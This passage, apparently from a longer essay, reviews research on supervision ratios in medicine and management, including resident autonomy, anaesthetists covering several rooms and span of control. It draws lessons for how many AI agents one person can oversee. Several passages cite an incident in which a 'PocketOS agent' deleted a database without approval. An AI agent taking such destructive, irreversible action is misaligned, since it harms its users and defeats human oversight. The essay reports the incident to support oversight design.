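Patients were no more likely to return if the resident had worked alone for 30 to 120 minutes (the 1.03 is not statistically significant). Beyond 120 minutes they were more likely to return, and beyond 210 minutes their treatment also cost more.

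The last column seems to show that early supervision is deadly. A much better explanation is that the sickest patients got an attending soonest, often perhaps because a worried resident called for help. The records can't show who started the contact. Chen and colleagues tried to adjust for how ill each patient was, but the adjustment clearly did not remove the whole difference. (Their conclusion also mentions higher mortality after long periods of independent work, but that applies only beyond about 400 minutes, according to a separate analysis.)

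The finding on return visits may have a similar problem. An attending who takes three hours to reach a patient may be working in a crowded department, and crowding could itself worsen care. The 120-minute boundary is also somewhat uncertain, because Chen and colleagues derived it from the same data they used to test it. They began with 30-minute groups and merged neighbouring groups that had similar results.

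The study also left out patients in the critical care area and those whom an attending saw first. Among the remaining patients, the researchers detected no harm from a delay of up to two hours. This doesn't show that a resident can safely be left alone for that long with a critically ill patient, such as someone who has just stopped breathing.

### Operating without the attending's hands

In surgery, researchers often measure supervision by whether the attending "scrubbed in", that is, washed and put on a sterile gown and gloves to operate. An attending who has not scrubbed in can watch and advise but cannot take over immediately.

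In *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, Oliver, Kunac and colleagues (2022) used records from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to find 138,750 operations that residents performed without an attending surgeon scrubbed in. They matched nearly all of these with similar operations in which an attending had helped the resident. Rates of death and complications within 30 days did not differ between the two groups, and the researchers concluded that giving residents more autonomy was safe and needed.

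Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon*, used records from the same system and got a less reassuring result. Attendings had scrubbed in for 85 percent of the 862,425 operations in their sample. They estimated that if those attendings had not scrubbed in, deaths within 30 days would have risen from 14.5 to 16.6 per 1,000 patients, and complications and readmissions would also have risen.

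Both results can be true because they concern different patients. Oliver and colleagues looked at operations where the attending had chosen not to scrub in, and found no sign that scrubbing in would have helped. Kashner and colleagues asked what would have happened to the other patients, whose operations were more complex on average, if their attendings had also stayed back. Attendings are probably good at judging which operations a resident can manage, which would explain both results. If so, it would be a mistake to apply the good results from the 15 percent to the other 85 percent.

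The estimate of extra deaths is uncertain, though, with a margin of error from almost none to about four per 1,000 patients. It also depends on the statistical model accounting for every reason attendings scrubbed in. The model may have missed some of those reasons, because in urology it links scrubbed attendings to more deaths. Tonelli and colleagues, whose study Kashner and colleagues discuss, analyzed the same set of veterans' records in two ways. They found that complications were more likely without a scrubbed attending when they adjusted for differences between patients, but equally likely when they compared matched pairs.

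Residents described as operating alone also usually had a senior surgeon close by. In Kashner and colleagues' sample, 91 percent of the attendings who had not scrubbed in were still in the operating room, and the rest were nearby.

The British study *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026) followed patients at 77 hospitals for four months after surgery. Residents performed 8,309 operations with a consultant (a senior surgeon) in the operating theatre and 3,056 without one. The risk of death was almost the same in both groups, but patients of unsupervised residents had fewer repeat operations and less than half the risk of acute kidney injury.

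A consultant's absence is unlikely to protect a patient's kidneys. The unsupervised residents had healthier patients to begin with. About 29 percent were in the two healthiest of the five grades that anaesthetists use, compared with 21 percent of the supervised residents' patients, and fewer had existing kidney failure. Goh and colleagues adjusted for many such differences, but probably not all. Their results suggest that hospitals choose suitable cases for residents to do alone, and give little reason to think that the consultant's absence is itself harmless.

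The choice to let a resident operate without a consultant sometimes turns out to be wrong. *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes of “Truly Autonomous” Senior Resident-Led with Consultant-Led Cardiac Surgery* covers operations at one centre between 2015 and 2024. Residents began 917 operations without a scrubbed consultant. In 114 of them, about one in eight, a consultant scrubbed in partway through because of complications or to help the operation along, even though the residents were senior and the patients were lower-risk.

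The researchers excluded those 114 cases and compared the outcomes of the other 803 with those of operations led by consultants. That is reasonable for judging how well residents do when they finish alone. But someone deciding whether to let a resident start alone needs the outcomes of all 917, since nobody can tell in advance which operations will go wrong.

### A specialist in the building at night

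Another trial, *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013), tested whether a senior doctor needs to be in the hospital at night. For a year, the researchers randomly assigned blocks of seven nights in a medical intensive care unit to one of two arrangements. Either an intensivist (a specialist in intensive care) was in the hospital, or the daytime intensivists were available by telephone while residents staffed the unit.

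In the trial, which had nearly 1,600 patients, Penn Medicine reported no clear benefit for deaths or length of stay from having an intensivist in the hospital overnight, even among patients who arrived at night and those who were most severely ill on admission. Many hospitals had already assumed that the specialist's presence would help. According to Socha (2013), in *Nighttime Intensivist Staffing in a Medical ICU*, a third of academic intensive care units in the United States had an intensivist in the hospital overnight.

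A specialist who arrives in the evening has to learn about patients whom the daytime doctor already knows. MDedge's *Nighttime intensivists don't improve ICU outcomes* mentions disruption from this change of doctor as a possible reason for the lack of improvement. Someone who takes over another person's AI agents for the night would have a similar disadvantage.

The trial is fairly strong evidence that a well-staffed unit can manage with a specialist available by telephone. It does not show that residents can manage without a specialist, because they could call one at any hour. The trial also covered only one unit at a university hospital, so its result may not hold in other units, although a later meta-analysis that combined it with three observational studies also found no link between night-time intensivists and deaths.

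Evidence from weekends, when hospitals have fewer senior staff, is harder to interpret. Ricciardi, Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Is the presence of medical trainees associated with increased mortality*, found that patients admitted at a weekend had 17 percent higher odds of dying in hospitals with 27 or more trainees than in hospitals with none. For weekday admissions, the odds were 5 percent higher. Weak supervision at weekends could explain the larger gap, but the researchers did not measure supervision, and hospitals with many trainees differ from other hospitals in many ways.

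### From closeness to numbers

All of these studies looked at how closely a senior doctor watches a trainee, and none varied the number of trainees per senior doctor to see when patients began to do worse. At the largest of the Taiwanese hospitals, 12 attendings typically worked with 26 residents and other junior doctors each day, or about two per attending, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether four per attending would have been worse.

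Joining rounds had no proven benefit in the Boston trial, but the attendings who skipped rounds still saw new patients and met the residents later the same day. With twice as many residents they might not have had time for either, so the trial doesn't show that attendings could skip rounds and take on that many.

The number of trainees limits how closely an attending can supervise them. In the Boston trial, teams spent 202 minutes a day discussing established patients, so an attending who joined two teams' rounds, one after the other, would spend nearly seven hours on rounds before seeing any new patients. Supervision ratios are easier to study where one senior doctor covers several patients at once, as some surgeons and anaesthetists do.

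### When to be present

The evidence suggests that attendings should be present for the difficult parts of the work and within reach for the rest. Hospitals already do much of this. In the Boston trial, attendings saw new patients with the residents under both arrangements. In Taiwan, the odds that an attending would step in within 30 minutes were about 50 percent higher in August, when new doctors start, than in January. At veterans' hospitals, attendings scrubbed in more often for complex operations. No trial has tested what happens when senior doctors stay away at these moments, and few hospitals would be willing to run one.

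For AI agents, the equivalent would be going through the plan with the agent before a large job, watching closely when it does a kind of work that is new to it, and approving anything irreversible. Supervising every routine step would probably add less. A supervisor who concentrates on those three points could supervise more agents than one who watches them all equally, though we can't estimate how many more from the medical studies.

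Attendings can do this because they know the resident and have examined the patient, or can do so. Residents also call them when worried, and ACGME requires programmes to specify when residents must call. Crane had much less to go on, because the PocketOS agent's job looked like the kind of work a sensible supervisor would leave unwatched. A surgeon in the next room can often scrub in when an operation starts to go badly, but the deletion was over before Crane could have stepped in.

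## What happens when one doctor covers several operations at once?

Someone stays beside a patient under anaesthesia throughout the operation, monitoring their breathing, blood pressure and heart rhythm. In the United States this is often a resident or a nurse anaesthetist, who is a nurse with specialist training. A senior doctor, whom this section calls the anaesthetist, directs several of them in different operating rooms. The University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* describes this arrangement as the country's most common way of providing anaesthesia.

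An anaesthetist covering several operating rooms is probably the closest human equivalent to someone supervising several AI agents. Each room has a competent worker who can carry on alone for long stretches. The anaesthetist moves between rooms, attends the most demanding moments and comes when called. Because the number of rooms per anaesthetist varies and hospitals record each patient's outcome, researchers can look for the point at which patients start to do worse.

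### From one room to four

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, compared 578,815 adults who had major surgery other than heart surgery at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The researchers used the times when anaesthetists signed in and out of each operation to calculate how many operations, on average, a patient's anaesthetist was covering during that patient's surgery. An anaesthetist who covered two operations for 90 minutes and four for the last 30 would count as covering 2.5.

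A bad outcome meant death within 30 days or a major complication, such as a heart or breathing problem, bleeding or an infection.

| Operations the anaesthetist covered, on average | Patients | Died or had a major complication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,555 | about 4.8% (estimate) |
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

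The rate of bad outcomes is 0.69 percentage points higher when a doctor covers three to four rooms than when they cover one to two, or about one extra bad outcome for every 145 patients. With two to three rooms, there is about one extra for every 530 patients compared with one to two. Both differences are statistically significant.

The single-room rate of about 4.8 percent is a rough calculation. Burns and colleagues compared the busier groups with the one-to-two group, so the single-room rate here is the one that would make the four groups average out to the overall rate of 5.19 percent given by the University of Michigan. Because the calculation mixes adjusted and overall rates, it could easily be wrong by a few tenths of a percentage point, which is as large as the gap between one room and two. The
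 result fits the trend but can't show that one room is safer than two.

For the single-room patients, the anaesthetist covered only that room while someone else gave the anaesthetic. Burns and colleagues excluded operations in which the anaesthetist did the whole job personally, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality*.

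The rise from 5.06 to 5.75 percent with twice as many rooms is a relative increase of 14 percent, but it is measured against all bad outcomes, including many complications that have little to do with the anaesthetist. If better supervision of the anaesthetic could prevent only a fifth of the bad outcomes, or about one per 100 patients, an extra 0.69 per 100 would be a rise of more than two thirds in the outcomes that the anaesthetist can influence. The fifth is an invented number, but the 14 percent is hard to apply to AI agents for the same reason, since their mistakes may depend much more, or much less, on the supervisor.

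### Did the extra rooms cause the harm?

Burns and colleagues used propensity-score matching because patients had not been randomly assigned to busier or less busy anaesthetists. They used recorded information about the patient, the operation and the hospital to estimate how likely each patient was to get an anaesthetist covering a given number of rooms. They then compared patients who had similar chances but whose anaesthetists covered different numbers of rooms.

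Matching can't account for factors that nobody recorded, such as the nurse's experience or how frail the patient looked that morning. As in the studies of residents, this probably makes light supervision look safer than it is. Sachin Kheterpal, an anaesthetist at Michigan, says that covering four rooms "should be reserved for situations where we think it's safe". If hospitals follow that advice, patients in the three-to-four group were healthier in ways that matching may have missed, and the true harm is larger than one in 145.

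Staff shortages could also bias the results in the other direction, making it look more harmful than it is for an anaesthetist to cover several rooms. When a hospital is so short of staff that each anaesthetist covers four rooms, it may also be short of nurses on the wards, where many complications develop. Matching similar hospitals would not fully remove this bias, because staffing at the same hospital can vary from week to week.

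A causal effect seems more likely than not, since the rate rises at each step and the most obvious bias would hide harm rather than create the appearance of it. The size of the effect is uncertain, and Kheterpal acknowledges that other researchers need to replicate the result. Kheterpal also suggests that addressing the cause could reduce adverse events for hundreds of thousands of patients, but these figures don't easily support that. At one extra bad outcome per 145 patients, even 100,000 extra bad outcomes would require 14.5 million patients whose anaesthetists were covering three to four rooms.

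The study included only operations in which residents did less than a quarter of the work, according to 2 Minute Medicine, so the results mostly concern nurse anaesthetists. A high ratio might be more dangerous with less experienced people in the rooms. The data also stop at four rooms, so they don't show whether the risk at eight would be slightly higher or several times higher.

### Why the busiest moment sets the limit

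On average, an anaesthetist with four rooms does not seem very busy. A three-hour operation might need the anaesthetist for 22 minutes at the start and 3 minutes at the end. By the fan-out formula, one anaesthetist could cover seven such rooms, or five if kept busy no more than 70 percent of the time. If those 25 minutes fell at random, an anaesthetist with three rooms would be needed in two rooms at once only about 5 percent of the time.

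Hospitals like to start the day's first operations together, so an anaesthetist covering several of them is needed in more than one room at once. If three patients are ready at 7:30 and each needs 22 minutes of the anaesthetist's time, the second waits until 7:52 and the third until 8:14. The anaesthetist may have plenty of spare time for the rest of the morning, but it comes too late to prevent these delays.

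Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, measured how often this kind of clash would happen. They used a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital to count how many patients were at a critical point in each minute. Critical points included induction (putting the patient to sleep), emergence (waking them up), turning an unconscious patient over, and emergencies such as very low blood pressure for ten minutes. They defined a "supervision lapse" as a period of at least five minutes when more patients were at critical points than there were anaesthetists to supervise them.

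The table shows the share of days with at least one lapse. The middle column leaves out critical points up to 8 a.m., as if the hospital had staggered its first operations or brought in extra anaesthetists for them. In the last column, staff also have to relieve one another for lunch and other breaks.

| Rooms per anaesthetist | Whole day | Without the early peak | Without the early peak, with breaks |
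|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 99% | 14% | 62% |

Two rooms per anaesthetist were too many on about a third of days, almost entirely because of the first hour or so. On at least 96 percent of days, the number of simultaneous critical points peaked by 8 a.m. With three rooms per anaesthetist, removing that peak cut the share of days with a lapse from 99 to 14 percent without reducing the number of operations.

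These figures assume that anaesthetists cover for each other. At two rooms each, 12 anaesthetists share 24 rooms, and a lapse occurs only when more than 12 patients need an anaesthetist at the same time. A lone anaesthetist with two rooms would have a lapse whenever both patients needed one at the same time. Epstein and Dexter also describe an earlier French simulation by Paoletti and Marty, in which the risk of a lapse with two rooms per anaesthetist ranged from 14 to 87 percent. The risk was lower with more rooms to share and higher with shorter operations. Adding one "floater", an anaesthetist with no rooms of their own, greatly reduced it.

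Most people who run AI agents have no colleague to cover for them, and their agents' jobs are often much shorter than an operation. Someone who gives five agents new work at nine o'clock may have five plans to check ten minutes later and then nothing to do until all five finish. Starting the agents ten minutes apart would let that person check each plan properly. The number of agents someone can supervise therefore depends on how many are likely to need attention at once, and an estimate based on their average demand over the day can be far too high.

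### A delay or a danger

In a letter to the journal, Abouleish and Stead objected to the word "lapses" in Epstein and Dexter's study, because the researchers had counted overlaps between periods they had defined themselves and had not observed what anaesthetists did. An anaesthetist might have delayed one of the operations, or already told the nurse by phone how to treat a change in the patient's condition.

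In its own letter, the American Society of Anesthesiologists drew a more useful distinction, between delays and risks to patients. If two patients are ready for induction and one has to wait, the surgeon loses a few minutes, but a patient whose blood pressure collapses while the anaesthetist is busy elsewhere may come to harm. Epstein and Dexter's headline figures count both as lapses.

The critics are right that a lapse on 99 percent of days does not mean a patient was in danger on all of those days. Emergencies made up only about 15 percent of the critical minutes in the study, and most of the rest were scheduled steps that could have waited. In their reply to the letters, Epstein and Dexter also describe the result in terms of waiting for an anaesthetist. But when three patients are ready and only two anaesthetists are free, one patient still has to wait or a team has to go ahead without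 an anaesthetist.

People also disagree about which moments need the senior doctor. Some of Epstein and Dexter's colleagues thought an anaesthetist could stay out of the room during induction if the case was simple, the nurse was experienced and the anaesthetist was immediately available. The American Society of Anesthesiologists replied that this was clearly not the standard of care. The same hospital could shorten its list of critical moments and run more rooms per anaesthetist without recording a lapse, but patients might be no safer. Epstein and Dexter argue that their own list was too short in places. For example, it did not count a blood pressure of 220/140 for 20 minutes if the operation was due to last only an hour, though a nurse would almost certainly have called for help.

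When two AI agents need their supervisor at once, whether this causes a delay or a danger depends partly on how people set them up. An agent that must wait for approval before it deletes anything only loses time, but one that goes ahead regardless, as the PocketOS agent did, can destroy a database. Someone whose agents all wait can safely take on slightly too many, since they will soon notice the queue.

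### Surgeons in two rooms

Some surgeons also cover more than one room. In overlapping surgery, junior surgeons begin the less critical parts of one operation while the senior surgeon completes the critical parts of another. Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit (2022) explain in *Double trouble with double-booking* that the aim is to avoid idle time between operations. They report that Massachusetts General Hospital paid more than $33 million in settlements connected with the practice, without accepting liability.

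*Association of Overlapping Surgery with Perioperative Outcomes* (Sun, Mello and colleagues, 2019) examined how this practice affects patients, using 66,430 operations at eight centres, including hip and knee replacements, spine surgery, heart bypasses and brain surgery. About one in eight operations overlapped with another by the same surgeon for at least an hour, or for its whole length if it took less than an hour.

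| | Overlapping | Not overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital, all patients | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Complications, all patients | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Deaths in hospital, high-risk patients | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Complications, high-risk patients | 29.2% | 27.0% |
| Average length of operation | 204 minutes | 173 minutes |

Across all patients, the differences in deaths and complications were not statistically significant. Among patients who were already at high risk before the operation, both differences were significant, with about one extra death for every 85 patients.

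Harvard Gazette's *With two major exceptions overlapping surgeries are safe overall* (2019) overstates the main result. The margin of error runs from 0.2 percentage points fewer deaths to 0.7 points more, and 0.7 points would be a large increase on a death rate of 1.6 percent. The researchers also followed patients only until they left hospital, so they would have missed later deaths and complications. A fairer reading is that overlapping surgery does little or no harm to most patients while they are in hospital, and probably some harm to the sickest.

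The extra half hour per operation is the clearest result for patients as a whole. Some of it may be time spent waiting for the senior surgeon, and some may come from junior surgeons working more slowly, but the totals don't show how much each contributes. Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes*, raise a similar problem with another study, which covered 87,000 operations. Its data did not show what was happening during the overlap or how experienced the people operating were. Leaving a nearly qualified resident to close a wound is much less risky than leaving a beginner to work near an artery.

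High-risk patients presumably do worse because they are more likely to need the senior surgeon at an unplanned moment. A supervisor with several AI agents could reduce the same risk by running routine jobs at the same time but running a job on the live database by itself.

### Why Medicare stops at four

Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays an anaesthetist for "medical direction" of up to four anaesthetics at once. The anaesthetist must personally take part in the most demanding procedures, including induction and emergence. Beyond four, the arrangement counts as "medical supervision". Medicare pays the anaesthetist less for this and, as Abouleish and Stead point out, requires much less involvement. Epstein and Dexter wrote in 2012 that accreditation requirements for training set a stricter limit of two rooms per anaesthetist when residents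 were giving the anaesthetics.

Medicare has another limit of four for clinics that train residents. To bill for a visit, the attending must normally see the patient or be there for the key part. Under the "primary care exception", the attending can bill for simpler visits that residents handle alone if the attending directs no more than four residents at a time, is immediately available and has no other duties.

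Both limits are conditions for payment, meant to ensure that a senior doctor who bills for a patient's care took a real part in it. Neither seems to come from research showing that care becomes unsafe above four. The anaesthesia limit dates from the 1980s, but Burns and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet studied how anaesthetists' overlapping work affected patients. Their results suggest that harm begins below four, and they have no data above four.

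Medicare's rule is therefore not evidence that one person can safely supervise four AI agents. Its requirement that the anaesthetist be present at dangerous steps, such as induction, is more useful than the number. If four patients are due at 7:30 and the anaesthetist spends 22 minutes with each, the last induction can't begin until 8:36. An anaesthetist who follows the rule can have four operations under way but can't start them all at once. A company could similarly limit how many agents one person may have running, and set a much lower limit, perhaps one, on how many may be at a dangerous step at the same time.

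## How many people can one manager supervise well?

Long before Medicare settled on four, writers on management recommended similar limits on the span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. The British general Sir Ian Hamilton wrote in 1921 that the average brain can handle three to six other brains. He thought a chief with two deputies would have too little to do, one with three would be fairly busy, and one with six would work a ten-hour day. He also described a politician who took charge of munitions with seventeen deputies, held up everyone's work and nearly died of overwork.

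Managers are a looser comparison for people running AI agents than anaesthetists are, because managers also hire, train and encourage their staff. But the number of people each manager supervises varies much more, from one to over a hundred, so managers provide evidence on ratios that no hospital would try in its operating rooms.

### Counting relationships

The best-known argument for a small number comes from a 1933 paper by V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, which Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration*. Graicunas thought managers underestimate their burden because they count only the people who report to them. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he has a relationship with each of them. He also has to deal with them as a pair, and each may behave differently when the other is there. What Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks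 of Dick also matter when they have to work together in Tom's absence. That makes six relationships for two subordinates.

For *n* subordinates, Graicunas counted:

- **Direct relationships**, one for each person: *n*
- **Cross relationships**, from each subordinate to each of the others: *n*(*n* − 1)
- **Group relationships**, one for each subordinate in each possible group: *n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)

The last formula works because any one subordinate can meet the manager along with any combination of the other *n* − 1. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, but one of them is empty, and Graicunas had already counted that as a direct relationship. Adding the three together gives:

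total relationships = *n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n* − 1)

| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

A sixth subordinate adds 20% to the team's capacity but raises the number of relationships from 100 to 222. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five subordinates and "most probably, only four".

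The formula doesn't produce that limit by itself. Graicunas assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are the numbers the formula gives for four subordinates. Someone who assumed 30 and 186 would have arrived at a limit of six subordinates. Graicunas did point out that most people can repeat back only about six digits, but remembering digits is a different task from managing people.

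A bigger problem is that some relationships take much more work than others. Rogers (1972), in *Span of Control*, a review for the US Army War College, notes that Graicunas ignored how often each relationship matters and how demanding it is. A manager with 12 subordinates who spent one minute a week on each of the 24,708 relationships would need 412 hours, but a week has only 168. Plenty of managers have 12 subordinates, so most of these relationships must take up no time. But two engineers who argue about the same design every day could take up a manager's afternoon.

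Graicunas recognised part of this, since he did not apply the limit to routine work or to subordinates whose work is unconnected to their colleagues' work. For example, the general of a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them commanded similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another.

Lyndall Urwick, who co-edited the 1937 book, later turned the argument into a rule that nobody could directly supervise "more than five, or at the most, six subordinates whose work interlocks". The requirement that their work interlocks excludes most factory floors and many offices.

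Companies often ignored the rule even at the top, where it should have applied best. Rogers describes a 1951 survey in which more than half of 100 large American companies had at least nine executives reporting to the president, and one president had 24. These companies' success in growing large is some evidence against a universal limit of six, but the survey didn't test whether they would have done better if their presidents had fewer direct reports.

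### What the right number depends on

By the time Rogers was writing, management theorists had largely stopped looking for one correct number. They had moved towards what is now called contingency theory, which holds that the best way to organise depends on the circumstances. In this view, the right span of control depends mainly on how routine the work is, how similar the subordinates' jobs are, how much those jobs depend on one another, and how easily the manager can see whether the work is going well.

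Luther Gulick, the other editor of the 1937 book, had already suggested that one person might direct dozens of workers if their work was routine, repetitive, measurable and alike, but only a few if it was varied and hard to measure. He also thought that stable organisations allow wider spans, because experienced workers need less supervision, and that people are harder to supervise when they are spread across several buildings. Joan Woodward's later study of British industrial firms found spans roughly similar to those Gulick suggested. *Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) reports that chief executives in her study had a median of six subordinates, while first-line supervisors in mass production averaged 50 and sometimes had as many as 90.

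Lockheed's missile and space division tried to turn these circumstances into a scoring system. It gave each manager's job points for six factors, such as how complex the work was, how much direction the staff needed and how much coordination the job involved. Having assistants reduced the total. It recommended four or five subordinates for middle managers with the highest scores and eight to eleven for those with the lowest. First-line supervisors could have about twice as many, so the recommendations ranged from four to roughly 22.

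Lockheed used the system only a few times. Rogers reports that it led to wider spans and fewer managers every time, but gives no evidence on whether the remaining managers supervised as well as before. The points reflected the company's judgement of what makes supervision hard, so the system is a useful list of things to consider, but it doesn't measure how many people a manager can supervise.

A manager's personality also affects the span. The retailer Sears preferred wide spans, but some of its store managers kept appointing intermediate supervisors. Sears moved these managers to stores with wide spans, and sent managers who liked to delegate to the stores with narrow ones. Each group promptly reorganised its new stores to match its old ones. Sears probably could not have found the best span by looking at what its managers chose, and a company that lets employees decide how many agents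 to run may have the same difficulty.

Sears also shows how misleading an organisation chart can be. On paper, 100 buyers reported to one manager, but the manager's four assistants supervised them too, so the real ratio was about 20 to 1.

### What happened to flights, accidents and patients

In *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* (2001), Jody Hoffer Gittell found that airline groups with fewer employees per supervisor coordinated better and had better flight departure performance. Many companies have cut supervisors in the hope that employees would take more responsibility, and Gittell had expected staff who worked well together to need fewer of them. According to *Relational Coordination as a Framework for Performance Improvement and Positive Change*, Gittell's wider project followed flight departures at nine sites of four airlines for 12 months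 and adjusted for differences between their products.

At American Airlines, each supervisor oversaw an average of 33.8 airport workers, almost four times the 8.7 at Southwest. Gittell's *Engaging Co-workers in Relational Leadership* describes American's supervisors as spending their limited time measuring delays and deciding which group to blame. One told Gittell that they only had time for "the bad apples". American's supervisors mostly saw numbers about the work, whereas Southwest's saw the work itself when they loaded bags and filled in during breaks. Southwest's supervisors also tried to find out why a flight had been late.

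Sites with more supervisors per worker tended to have better quality, faster turnarounds and higher productivity. But there were only nine sites, and Southwest differed from American in many other ways, including its expectation that managers help with physical work. The interviews make it plausible that smaller spans helped, but a company might gain very little from hiring more supervisors if they stayed in their offices.

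Gittell's explanation also differs from Graicunas's. Graicunas thought interdependent work needs narrow spans because the manager has to track so many relationships. But Gittell cites research in which supervisors did not spend significantly more time coordinating when the work was more interdependent. Instead, the workers coordinated more among themselves, and having a supervisor nearby helped them develop shared goals and understand the results of their work.

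The evidence on safety is more ambiguous. *Empowerment, span of control, and safety performance in work teams* (Hechanova-Alampay and Beehr, 2001) studied 531 employees in 24 groups at a large American chemical company that had recently cut its workforce. An anonymous survey measured unsafe behaviour, company records provided data on accidents and spans, and trained raters judged how much control each group had over its own work. Groups with wider spans behaved less safely and had more accidents, while groups with more control did better on both.

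Span and control together accounted for a third of the variation in safety, but span predicted nothing beyond what control already did. Overstretched supervisors may leave their groups with less real control, which then leads to accidents, or badly run sites may have both wide spans and little control. Span and control tend to go together, and with only 24 groups it is hard to separate their effects.

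Patients may be less safe when a nurse manager supervises more staff. *Nurse Manager Span of Control in Hospital Settings* (Boned-Galán, López-Ibort and Gascón-Catalán, 2023) reviewed 21 studies, three of which looked at outcomes for patients. One, by Cupit and colleagues, found four times as many medication errors and three times as many hospital infections in units whose managers had wider spans. Another, by Wong and colleagues, also linked wide spans to more medication errors, infections and workplace accidents, though it measured span with a score that includes the complexity of the manager's job as well as the number of staff.

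A fourfold difference is far too large to attribute to the manager's span alone. When anaesthetists covered about twice as many rooms, bad outcomes rose by 14 percent, and an anaesthetist is much closer to the patient than a nurse manager is. Managers with many nurses often have more patients too, and Boned-Galán and colleagues don't mention any adjustment for this. Still, if the number of patients explained everything, these managers' units should also have had more falls, and they did not. Medication errors and infections may depend more than falls do on whether somebody checks that staff follow procedures.

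The results for nurses themselves were mixed. Some studies found that staff were less satisfied under managers with wide spans, and others found no difference. A Danish study found that wide spans gave nurses more flexibility and room to develop, but that nurses saw their managers as distant. In one American project, adding a nurse manager in four units improved staff commitment. This is better evidence than a comparison of existing units because the project changed the number of managers, but more committed staff doesn't necessarily mean safer patients.

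### Where wider spans did better

Meier and Bohte found slightly better results in school districts where each administrator supervised more teachers. They used four years of data from 678 school districts in Texas, where the average school administrator supervised 13.8 teachers. They adjusted for pupils' poverty and ethnicity, teachers' pay and experience, class size and spending on teaching.

Each additional teacher per administrator was associated with an average test score 0.11 points higher. Among middle managers, each additional school administrator per central-office administrator was associated with a score 0.31 points higher. Both differences are small, and they are less certain than they look because the analysis treats the same district in four different years almost as if it were four districts. A district with poor results might also hire more administrators to deal with them,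 which would make narrow spans look harmful.

Meier and Bohte also tested Woodward's suggestion that organisations do best when their spans are close to the average for their type. Texas districts further from the expected spans had slightly higher scores. This is a reason to be careful about copying other companies' ratios.

The contrast between schools and airlines fits the contingency view fairly well. Teachers are trained professionals who mostly work in separate classrooms, and a colleague's bad lesson does not stop them from teaching. A flight cannot leave until the fuelers, cleaners, caterers, baggage handlers and crew have all finished their work. However, neither study was designed to test this explanation, and test scores would not show whether administrators with many teachers had missed a serious incident.

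### Emergency crews and ordinary companies

Emergency response still uses the old rule of five. *ICS Feature*, a training document from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), sets a range of three to seven subordinates per supervisor and recommends no more than five. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* calls the ratio of one supervisor to five subordinates only a guideline, since the right number varies with the incident, the task, the hazards and the distance between people. An older training text, *Command and Management Under NIMS*, allows exceptions mainly when the work carries less risk or people are close together.

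None of this material cites a study showing that supervisors make more mistakes with eight people than with five. The standard's most practical feature is that it lets an overloaded supervisor appoint subordinate supervisors or move people to other groups, even during an incident.

Splitting groups in this way is expensive because it requires more supervisors. Meier and Bohte calculate that an organisation with 600 workers needs 202 supervisors, in five layers, if each supervisor has four subordinates, but only 150, in four layers, if each has five. Rogers notes that extra layers can also make communication worse, because information can be lost or misunderstood each time somebody passes it upwards. A person at the top of several layers may know very little about what any particular worker did.

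According to Harter's Gallup article *Span of Control*, the average manager in an ordinary American company supervised 10.9 people in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025. The median is only five or six, and the average is higher because a minority of managers have very large teams. About two thirds of managers have fewer than ten people, while 13 percent have 25 or more.

Harter recommends a meaningful conversation of 15 to 30 minutes with each employee every week. At 30 minutes each, that takes 6 hours for a team of 12 and 12.5 hours for a team of 25. The typical manager spends 40 percent of their time on their own work, which leaves 24 hours of a 40-hour week for everything else. Weekly conversations with 25 people would take about half of those 24 hours, not counting any time spent checking their work.

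Gallup found that employees who strongly agreed that they had received such feedback were much more engaged, whatever the size of their team. But engaged employees can still make mistakes, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, and the survey doesn't show how often a manager with 25 people would notice them.

### What carries over to agents

An agent doesn't need encouragement, a career plan or a weekly chat, so its supervisor can skip much of a manager's usual work. That alone would let one person supervise far more agents than employees. But managers can supervise 20 or 30 people partly because those people supervise themselves and one another. When a colleague took a three-hour lunch, Southwest's employees usually dealt with it without involving the supervisor. A worker at a chemical plant has an obvious personal reason to avoid accidents, whereas the agent that deleted PocketOS's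 database had no job or reputation to lose.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats management structures designed for people as a reasonable starting point for agents, but leaves open whether they will remain the best approach. The factors in contingency theory seem more likely to carry over than any of the numbers. Interdependence is the clearest example. Someone with six agents fixing bugs in six unrelated projects can check each fix separately. If all six change the same program, one agent might rename a field in the customer records while another writes code that relies on the old name. Each change looks correct by itself, and such a conflict could arise between any of the 15 pairs of agents.

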